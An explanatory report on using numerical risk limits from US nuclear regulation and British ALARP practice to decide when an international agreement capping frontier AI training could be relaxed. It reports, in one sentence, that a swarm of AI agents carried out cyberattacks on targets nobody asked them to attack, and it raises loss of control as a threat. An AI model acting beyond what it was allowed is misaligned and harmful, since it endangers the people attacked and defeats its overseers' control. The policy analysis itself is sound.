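# Using numerical risk limits from nuclear and industrial safety to decide when AI restrictions can be lifted

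## Why a risk number is proposed as the condition for lifting AI restrictions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which in 2026 come from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to restrict the development of such systems by international agreement, because they fear a catastrophe. Someone might engineer a pandemic with an AI system's help, or there might be a *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. One proposal for deciding when to end the restrictions comes from nuclear and industrial safety, where regulators of reactors and chemical plants have worked for decades with stated probabilities of accident or death. An AI agreement could let development resume once the probability of catastrophe fell below a stated number.

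### What an agreement would restrict

A simple example of an AI restriction is a cap on training computation, which forbids any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of these operations, run on specialised chips, and more operations have generally produced a more capable model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, published a draft agreement of this kind in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) and accept monitoring, and nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴. By 2025, developers had already trained an estimated 30 models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ operations each, over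 ten times the proposed cap.

Computation is a practical thing for a treaty to limit because inspectors can monitor hardware more easily than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Under the MIRI draft, states would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities. US and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run above the reporting threshold.

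People worry about AI's capabilities, and computation is only a proxy for them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI would keep improving under a cap on computation, because developers would still find better training data and more efficient algorithms. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts some research, and a technical body could revise the thresholds. Finke also considers restricting capabilities directly, for instance by forbidding systems that can replicate themselves without human help. Such a rule might not need a separate provision for ending it, because it would bind only the dangerous systems. But nobody has yet defined such capabilities in a way that holds up against developers trying to evade the definition, and Finke favours a cruder restriction that is easier to check, together with a condition for relaxing it.

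That condition is a *lift condition*, which means that meeting it loosens or ends a restriction in an AI agreement. (Finke calls this a "relaxation condition".) If the agreement caps computation, the parties raise the cap when they find that the condition holds, say from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁵. Raising the cap high enough has the same effect as removing it.

### Why most proposals foresee an end

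Restrictions on AI can delay its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If anything close to that is right, a great many people would die during a long delay who could have been saved. Finke writes that most proposals to limit AI development envision an end to the limits because of these forgone benefits. Governments will also want a way out for reasons of sovereignty, since their view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than their view of most other treaty subjects. MIRI describes its own draft as providing "breathing room", which researchers would use to work out how to design superhuman AI safely.

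Some people want permanent restrictions on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled legislation in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N* (Barrett, 2026) describes the ban as permanent. Only a temporary ban needs a condition for lifting it, and Finke finds that how restrictions would end has received little attention, because the first work on agreements to restrict AI naturally concentrated on the restrictions themselves.

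### The political setting in late 2026

Slowing AI became a mainstream political subject within a few months. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. It argued for slowing the growth of capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay's direction, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training",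 and hoped for an extra year or two to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) sets out the levels of international agreement that Amodei considers possible. He sees a ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible, followed by shared tests before release and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, with a full pause the hardest. Critics such as the former Trump official David Sacks replied that a slowdown lets China catch up. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead.

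Governments have not gone nearly as far. After a summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). They did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

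No treaty caps frontier AI, so none has a clause that would lift the cap when a risk falls below a set number. Older treaties don't provide a model for such a clause. Finke reviewed the main agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

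### From "when it is safe" to a number

Amodei's essay calls for companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it. The intent is clear, but a treaty with this wording would leave the parties to decide later what counts as adequate, when each would know which answer suited it. A company ready to train a new model would have reason to say the danger had passed. A government whose companies were behind might argue for more caution until they caught up. Finke expects that firms with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition whatever its intent, and that other actors might spend resources on keeping the agreement in force even after development had become safe.

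Calling something "safe" also implies a numerical limit on risk, even if nobody has written it down. Passengers call flying safe, although aircraft sometimes crash, because crashes are rare enough. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people do not tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant failures of AI.

A written risk limit seems to make it easier to agree on when to lift AI restrictions. The parties would set the limit when they signed the agreement, before anyone knew whose model would be the first to be judged against it, and it would apply equally to a laboratory in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco. A government that wanted restrictions eased would have to show that the risk had fallen below the limit, which is a narrower task than persuading a rival to share its general confidence. Industries that most people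 accept living near already use such limits. One published proposal gives a figure for AI of 0.002 percent, or 1 in 50,000.

Two of Finke's criteria for a good lift condition help to explain why a risk number is attractive. They are accuracy (the condition holds only if the signatories have dealt with the danger) and verifiability (nobody can dispute whether it holds), and in general more of one means less of the other. A fixed expiry date is perfectly verifiable but has almost no connection to the danger. An "established consensus" that methods for controlling superhuman AI work, which Finke quotes from a 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is much more accurate but much harder to verify. A risk number seems to offer both, because it refers to the danger itself and anyone can see whether it is below the limit. However, someone still has to use judgement to estimate the risk.

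### The vocabulary of risk

In safety engineering, *risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A tank of chlorine beside a school is a greater risk than the same tank in a desert, even if both are equally likely to leak. *Probability* is the likelihood, expressed as a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), such as 1/6 for rolling a six with a fair die.

A *frequency per year* is the number of times an event is expected to happen in a year. If a type of tank leaks on average once in 200 years of operation, its leak frequency is 0.005 per year. For rare events, the frequency is almost the same number as the probability of at least one event in the year, and engineers often switch between the two without saying so. The probability grows over longer periods. If an event has a probability p each year, the probability that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.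 A chance of 1 in 50,000 each year becomes about 1 in 500 over a century. A risk limit given as a percentage therefore needs to state the period it covers.

*Individual risk* is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. *Societal risk* is the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people at once, usually stated for each number of deaths. Regulators need both measures because two industries can have the same individual risk but very different societal risks. Suppose that in one industry, 100,000 people work in scattered workshops and accidents kill one of them a year on average. In another, a town of 100,000 people surrounds a single plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion killing everybody. Each person's individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year in both industries, and the average number of deaths is also the same, but only the second industry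 could kill 100,000 people in one accident.

A *risk limit* is a probability or frequency of harm above which an activity is not allowed. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, a plant that exposes its neighbours to a higher chance of death must close. A *safety goal* is a level of risk that a regulator aims for, without the legal force of a limit. The same regulator might set a goal of 1 in a million and still let a plant run at 1 in 500,000. A condition for lifting AI restrictions has to work like a limit, because the cap either goes up or stays where it is.

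Most numbers in this field are small and are written as powers of ten. Lowering the exponent by one means the event is ten times rarer, so 10⁻³ is 1 in 1,000 and 10⁻⁴ is 1 in 10,000. The examples below are averages for US residents, calculated from rounded annual totals and a population of about 340 million, then rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Chance in one year | Written as | Example |
|---|---|---|
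| 1 in 100 | 10⁻² | Dying of any cause (about 3 million deaths) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | Dying of any cause between the ages of 15 and 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Dying in a road crash (about 40,000 deaths) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | Dying in a fire (between 3,000 and 4,000 deaths) |
| 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | Dying in a civil aviation accident, usually in a small private aircraft (about 350 deaths) |
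| 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁷ | Dying from a lightning strike (about 20 deaths) |

The figure of 0.002 percent is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Read as a yearly chance of death, it would fall between road crashes and fires.

### Two questions that a number combines

Every figure in the table comes from counting past deaths. Nobody can count AI catastrophes this way, so two questions need to be considered separately, even though a single number appears to settle both.

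Evidence alone cannot settle what level of risk is tolerable. The answer also depends on what people stand to gain from the activity, who bears the danger and whether they agreed to it, and, in a treaty, what the parties negotiate. Governments have accurate counts of road deaths, for example, but still argue about speed limits.

The other question is whether anyone can tell that the risk has fallen to the tolerable level. Washington and Beijing might quickly agree on a limit of 1 in a million, but one side's experts might put the actual risk at 1 in 10 million and the other side's at 1 in 10. Finke warns that even with an unambiguous condition, the parties may lack evidence that they all trust. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told Huamani and Chan that AI regulation in general will have less force until companies develop "scientifically valid"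 ways of testing and measuring their models.

Negotiators can write 10⁻⁶ into an agreement as easily as 10⁻³, but the lower figure is much harder to demonstrate. If the parties tighten the limit out of caution, they may set one that no developer could show it had met.

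## How US nuclear regulators set and use their safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Since the late 1990s it has used figures derived from those goals to decide when a plant may relax a safety requirement. This procedure is the closest nuclear precedent for lifting an AI restriction at a stated level of risk, although the NRC has never based the decision on the number alone.

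### Why the NRC wanted a number

US law requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public, and Congress left it to the regulator to define that. In the 1950s nobody could calculate the probability of a reactor accident, so regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required each plant to cope with them. These rules are *deterministic requirements*, which a plant must meet whatever the calculated probability of an accident. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators in this period never directly addressed how safe was safe enough.

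In 1975, a large government study of reactor accidents introduced a method for calculating the risk. *Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) breaks an accident into smaller failures and combines their probabilities. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that reviews the NRC's work, proposed a first set of trial goals in 1980. For each kind of risk, it suggested an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower number to aim for. It also wanted to treat an accident that killed many people at once as somewhat worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. The NRC left both ideas out of its final policy.

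### The 1986 goals and their arithmetic

The NRC published its policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986), after two workshops, two drafts and a two-year trial. The statement sets two qualitative goals. The first is that individual members of the public should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from nuclear plants. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of generating electricity by competing means, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

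Regulators use two numerical objectives to judge whether a plant achieves these goals. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, meaning death soon after a very large dose of radiation, should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

In 1986, accidents killed about 95,000 of 240 million Americans, or 4 in 10,000, and cancer killed about 470,000, or 2 in 1,000. The accident rate is usually rounded up to 5 in 10,000.

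| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | Those within 1 mile of the site boundary | Those within 10 miles of the site |
| Existing yearly risk | 5 × 10⁻⁴ (all accidents) | 2 × 10⁻³ (all cancers) |
| Multiplied by 0.1 percent | 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 in 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 in a million |

Both are averages. Analysts add up the estimated risks of everyone in the area and divide by the number of people. If nobody lives within a mile, they assume one person lives a mile away.

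The death statistics don't show that 0.1 percent is a better share than 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The Commission chose it as low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, had suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed neighbour, which is 20 times the Commission's figure for prompt death. A limit set as a share of everyday risk also changes when that risk does. Accidents killed about 220,000 of 335 million Americans in 2023, partly because the statistics count most drug overdoses as accidents, and 0.1 percent of that rate is nearly 7 in 10 million. An AI agreement would have to specify whether its limit was a fixed number or a share of a changing risk.

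The objectives leave out several things that matter for AI. The cancer objective is meant to represent risk to society, but the advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that it measures individual risk, because it does not account for the number of people affected. The Commission also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, and promised to keep them very low by other means. This exclusion is relevant to AI because an engineered pandemic would also begin with a deliberate act.

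### Why the NRC uses core damage and large releases instead of deaths

To check a plant against the two objectives directly, analysts have to follow each possible accident through three stages. First they calculate how equipment failures could damage the reactor core, and then whether radioactive material would escape from the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Finally they estimate where the wind would carry it, how quickly people would leave and how many would die. Each stage adds uncertainty, and the plant's operator has no control over the weather or the evacuation roads. The advisory committee concluded in 1996 that relying only on the health objectives was impractical for routine decisions about individual plants.

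The NRC therefore uses two surrogates, measures from the earlier stages that stand in for deaths. *Core damage frequency* (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that badly damage the core, and its benchmark is 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. *Large early release frequency* (LERF) is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people can be evacuated, and its benchmark is 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

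The core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 is older than the 1986 policy. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed it so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all the reactors the Forum expected the country to have. The Commission included the figure in its 1982 and 1983 drafts, dropped it from the final statement, and brought it back in 1990 as a benchmark for rules about preventing accidents.

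The 1986 statement suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define the term. NRC staff spent several years looking for a definition, but every candidate made the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve. At a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, each release could kill half the people living within a mile, and the average neighbour's chance of prompt death would still be within the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The NRC gave up on finding a definition in 1993.

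Two years later the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the electricity industry, introduced the narrower idea of a large *early* release, since prompt deaths depend mainly on radiation that arrives before people have left. From existing risk studies, NRC staff estimated that a frequency of 10⁻⁵ would be low enough to meet the objective for prompt deaths. At that frequency, the objective is met if a release gives the average person within a mile up to a 5 percent chance of dying promptly (10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷). For core damage at a frequency of 10⁻⁴, the equivalent limit on the chance of dying of cancer is 2 percent (10⁻⁴ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶).

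Together, the two benchmarks also split the required risk reduction between preventing accidents and containing them. A plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ meets the release benchmark only if no more than one in ten core damage accidents leads to a large early release.

These surrogates work because engineers know the physical steps that lead from a reactor accident to deaths. An accident is very unlikely to kill people nearby unless the core is damaged and radioactive material escapes. A surrogate for AI catastrophe would also need to be an earlier, measurable event that occurs on nearly every route to catastrophe.

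### Why they remained goals

The NRC does not shut down a plant just because its calculated risk is above a safety goal. The 1986 statement said that the goals neither replaced the regulations nor served as the sole basis for a licensing decision. In 1990 the Commission noted that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required, but it decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain for the objectives to become licensing standards. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) reported that the Commission told its staff in 2000 to write into the policy that the goals were "goals" and not limits.

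US law already required nuclear plants to provide adequate protection, a standard that no regulation expresses as a probability. The NRC presumes that a plant meets this standard if it complies with the regulations, but can demand more if someone discovers an unforeseen hazard. William Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, argued in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) that calculated risk is an important measure of safety but does not capture everything that goes into judging adequate protection, such as the quality of construction and maintenance.

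The NRC instead uses the goals to decide how far to go beyond adequate protection. Under its Backfit Rule, the NRC can generally order an existing plant to add a further safety feature only if the feature would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. NRC staff use the core damage benchmark to screen such proposals before analysing their costs in detail.

In 1998 the advisory committee again proposed using two numbers, an upper limit on risk and a lower safety goal. The NRC would act immediately if a plant's risk was above the limit, look for improvements worth their cost if it was between the limit and the goal, and do nothing if it was below the goal. Travers replied that the Backfit Rule already created three similar regions, and that the staff would consider a numerical definition of adequate protection only after more experience. As a result, the US has numerical safety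 goals but no numerical limit above which a plant is considered too dangerous to run.

This weakens the nuclear precedent for lifting AI restrictions based on a number alone. The NRC did not trust risk calculations enough to make them decisive, even for reactors, which engineers had run for decades. It could leave the number as a goal because it had many deterministic requirements to enforce. The parties to a new AI agreement would have fewer tested rules, so a binding number would be more tempting, but they would also have less protection if it were wrong.

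### The attempt to make core damage a goal in its own right

The advisory committee recommended in 1996 that preventing core damage become a fundamental goal with the same standing as protecting health. *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's staff, gives arguments for and against the change. In its favor, the goal would show that the Commission wanted to prevent such accidents whether or not they harmed the public. People might understand it more easily than a health goal, and analysts could calculate it with less uncertainty because they would not have to predict what happens after a core melts.

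The main objection was that the surrogate would be stricter than the health objectives it stood for. Some plants met the health objectives but had a core damage frequency above 10⁻⁴, so they would fail even though the NRC considered them safe enough. Callan also warned that without a goal for the containment, a plant could have a weak containment and still meet every goal.

At a public workshop in 1999, industry representatives said that raising the benchmark to a goal would in effect create a new and much more conservative safety goal. The consumer group Public Citizen worried instead that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations, and it doubted that the risk calculations were valid. Travers proposed a compromise that would make preventing core damage a qualitative goal and keep 10⁻⁴ as a benchmark, and he saw no significant disadvantage in it.

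The Commission rejected the compromise in June 2000 and gave no reason in its direction. In 2001 it refused to issue the revised policy statement. It told the staff to return with a more significant revision once they had made more progress in using risk information, but the 1986 text is still in effect.

The objection about strictness would apply to AI too. If the parties to an agreement choose a surrogate because it is easier to measure than the chance of catastrophe, and later make it the legal test, they will have changed how much safety they demand, perhaps without deciding to.

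### How a plant gets a requirement relaxed

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a plant's *licensing basis*, the set of requirements and commitments under which it may operate. For example, an operator might want to test a valve less often or take longer over a repair. The guide first appeared in 1998, and its third revision is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Operators can use another method, but they still have to justify the change.

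The process has four parts, and an operator may go back and forth between them.

1. The operator defines the change, identifies the equipment and procedures it affects, and finds out why the original requirement existed. The NRC also expects it to look for places where requirements should become stricter.
2. Engineers analyse the change by traditional methods and by PRA.
3. The operator plans how to carry out the change and monitor its effects.
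4. It submits the request with enough documentation for the NRC to check the reasoning.

The change must satisfy all five principles. It must comply with current regulations (unless the operator is explicitly requesting an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, increase risk by at most a small amount, and be monitored afterwards. Only the increase in risk has numerical limits, all expressed per reactor-year.

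| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ ("very small") | Below 10⁻⁷ | Will consider the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ ("small") | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Will consider it if the plant's totals are below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Will not normally consider it |

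NRC staff will consider a request that falls inside a band, but they may not approve it. The boundaries in the guide are indicative, and staff examine a request more closely as the risk increase or the plant's total risk gets larger.

*Defence in depth* means having several successive protections, so that the public stays safe if one fails. The NRC guide describes four layers: a robust plant in which problems are rare, systems that prevent core damage when problems occur, a containment, and protection of the public by remote siting and evacuation. According to the guide, these layers are needed even when the calculated risk is low, because neither the PRA nor the traditional analysis includes unknown or unforeseen failures, and a further barrier may stop an accident that nobody thought of. A *safety margin* is the gap between the conditions a component will face and those at which it would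 fail.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators to power its cooling pumps if the electricity grid fails. It is allowed to run for 3 days with one generator under repair before it has to shut down. The operator asks to extend this limit to 14 days. The figures in this example are invented.

The plant's core damage frequency is normally 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. While one of its two generators is out of service, the frequency rises by 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The operator expects the change to add 11 days a year with one generator out of service. Averaged over the year, the increase is 8 × 10⁻⁵ × 11/365, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

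That falls in the "small" band, so the plant's total risk matters. The new total is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, below the limit of 10⁻⁴. If one in twenty of the additional accidents would lead to a large early release, the frequency of such releases rises by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is also "small". The plant's total for large early releases is 2 × 10⁻⁶, below the benchmark of 10⁻⁵, so the request meets the numerical limits.

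The NRC would then ask what happens if the grid fails during those 11 days, when the plant depends on one generator. The operator might offer to bring in a portable generator. Under the guide, temporary measures like this are acceptable, but permanent engineered systems are preferable. The operator has to show that it isn't relying too much on temporary measures and that one generator can power the fuel cooling with margin to spare. A companion guide has further tests for longer repair times, since a yearly average doesn't show that the risk triples during the repair.

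If the NRC approves the change, the operator records how often the generators fail and how long repairs take. The operator has to take corrective action if the working generator fails twice as often as the analysis assumed.

Now suppose a second plant makes the same request with a total core damage frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. It can't use the "small" band because its total is above 10⁻⁴. It could ask for an increase below 10⁻⁶, but that would allow only about four extra days a year, and the NRC might well ask what the plant was doing to reduce its total.

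### What a lift condition could take from the guide

According to the NRC guide, the agency could have let plants drop any measure not needed for adequate protection, unless that measure substantially reduced risk at a justifiable cost. It chose instead to permit only small increases in risk, because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

The guide also makes it harder to misuse the numbers. The NRC considers the cumulative effect of a plant's changes, so an operator cannot ignore a series of risk increases because each one looks negligible. An operator may combine several changes in one request, but may not offset a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a leaking steam generator tube, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes. Without that rule, an operator could use a very uncertain estimate about earthquakes to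 justify a real increase in the risk from common events.

An AI agreement could copy much of this approach. A developer would ask for a specific relaxation, such as one training run above the cap on computation. It would have to show that the added risk was small and that independent safeguards would still work if the risk estimate were wrong. It would also have to accept monitoring that could lead the parties to restore the cap.

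The bands themselves are harder to copy. They apply to small changes at a plant whose total risk analysts have already calculated, and no AI developer has a comparable baseline. Raising a cap tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, could produce abilities nobody has tested, so it resembles licensing a new type of reactor more than extending the time allowed for a repair. The NRC can also order a plant to go back to the old repair time, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once copies have leaked.

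### The changes proposed in 2026

The NRC is now proposing to give the numbers a larger role, after President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations in May 2025. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a proposed rule would let operators use calculated risk in deciding whether they can make a minor change without NRC approval. The change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk of core damage and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the risk of a large early release, half the "very small" thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The plant's total risks would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ respectively, and the requirements for defence in depth and safety margins would remain.

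A draft guide that accompanies the rule sorts by frequency the events that can start an accident. Designers would analyse events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years with the traditional pessimistic methods, and those expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years with realistic ones. They could generally ignore anything rarer as not credible. They would classify each event by the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range for its frequency. This is more cautious than the 1986 policy, which uses average estimates, because a low average alone would not exempt an event from analysis.

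The advisory committee supports the proposals in general. But it warns that the drive to remove prescriptive requirements could introduce new weaknesses, and that using PRA directly in these decisions raises questions about the quality of each plant's calculations. It also doubts that compliance with the existing rules automatically gives new types of reactor enough defence in depth, because the NRC based those rules on experience with conventional reactors. Core damage may also be a poor benchmark for new types whose cores are very different. In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on a further draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes acceptable ways to develop broader measures.

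### Goals in other countries

Many countries use figures close to the American ones but are stricter with new plants. In 1999, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ for existing reactors and 10⁻⁵ for new ones. Canada's goals for new plants are 10⁻⁵ for core damage and 10⁻⁶ for a large release. Finland requires designers of new plants to show a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ and a frequency below 5 × 10⁻⁷ for releases of radioactive caesium above a set amount. The NRC considered 10⁻⁵ for advanced designs in 1990 and rejected it, but applauded the industry for adopting it voluntarily.

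Countries also differ over which harms to count. The American objectives are about deaths, and NRC staff recommended against a separate goal for contaminated land in 2000 because their tools for predicting contamination were too weak. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan showed how much harm a count of deaths can miss, since radiation killed few people, if any, but well over 100,000 had to leave their homes. In 2013 the NRC reconsidered the economic damage from such accidents and chose to update its cost-benefit guidance without adding a goal.

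Japan did add one in 2013. Its new Nuclear Regulation Authority started from the country's existing draft benchmarks of 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for containment failure. It added that a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, about a hundredth of the amount from Fukushima, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. This frequency excludes releases caused by deliberate attacks.

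Japan is still debating what role these goals should have. Japan's nuclear authority treats them as aims for regulation and does not require a reactor to meet them before restarting, so courts have had to judge for themselves how small a risk is tolerable. In 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped a reactor at Ikata because a volcano about 130 kilometres away might erupt catastrophically. In 2018 it let the reactor restart, reasoning that Japanese society accepts the risk of such an unlikely eruption.

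## Britain's tolerability bands and the duty to keep reducing risk

Unlike the United States, Britain has a numerical limit on the risk from a reactor. It also has a lower figure at which regulators usually stop asking for improvements. British law requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it, even below both figures, until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is the duty to keep risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP).

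### A test from a coal mine

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to make roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that propping up all its roadways would cost too much, and the Court of Appeal ruled against it. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and would escape liability only by showing "a gross disproportion" between them.

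The owner therefore has to take a precaution even if its cost and benefit are about equal, and also carries the burden of proof. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to almost all work, requiring employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable".

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites. According to its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), ONR treats ALARP, *ALARA* ("as low as reasonably achievable", the usual term in radiation protection) and the phrase in the Act as one test. The law sets the goal and leaves each operator to show how it has met that goal. If ONR wrote detailed design rules instead, it would take over some of the operator's responsibility for safety.

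### Three bands of risk

*Edwards* left open whether a risk could be so high that no cost of reducing it would justify accepting it, or so low that nobody needed to worry about it. The question came up in the 1980s at the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish guidance on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992), and extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

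| Band | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable only if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
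| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low. Regulators seldom ask for more, but the legal duty remains |

HSE called a risk "tolerable" if people live with it for the sake of a benefit and someone keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. It set the upper line for workers at about the level of risk that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs accepted. The upper line for the public is ten times lower, because neighbours have the risk imposed on them and earn no wage from it. That line was also close to the risk of dying on the roads, where crashes killed about 5,000 of Britain's 57 million people in 1988. The lower line, a risk of one in a million a year, is small compared with the other risks of daily life.

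HSE called these figures guidelines, to be read with common sense. They are judgements about what people will put up with, like the NRC's choice of 0.1 percent, but they apply to a different person. The NRC averages the risk over everyone who lives near a plant. ONR considers the member of the public most at risk, such as an imaginary resident at the site boundary whose habits bring the greatest exposure to radiation. An operator can't dilute that person's risk by counting thousands of people who live further away. (ONR has a separate target for accidents that could kill 100 people or more.)

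### The nuclear regulator's paired figures

ONR turns the bands into pairs of targets for nuclear sites. The upper target is the *basic safety level* (BSL), which ONR expects any new facility to meet. The lower target is the *basic safety objective* (BSO), the point at which ONR's inspectors need not press for further risk reduction.

Some of the targets are radiation doses, measured in millisieverts (mSv). Multiplying a dose by the usual international estimate of roughly 5 percent per sievert, or 1 in 20,000 per millisievert, gives the risk of death. The table gives three of the pairs from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles*, with the converted risk in brackets.

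| Yearly target | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to a radiation worker in normal operation | 20 mSv (10⁻³) | 1 mSv (5 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Dose to a member of the public in normal operation | 1 mSv (5 × 10⁻⁵) | 0.02 mSv (10⁻⁶) |
| Risk that an accident kills a given member of the public | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The two dose levels in the BSL column are also legal limits. The BSO is not legally binding and mainly saves inspectors' time. An operator must take any reasonably practicable measure to reduce risk even after reaching the BSO, but may stop before reaching it if the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

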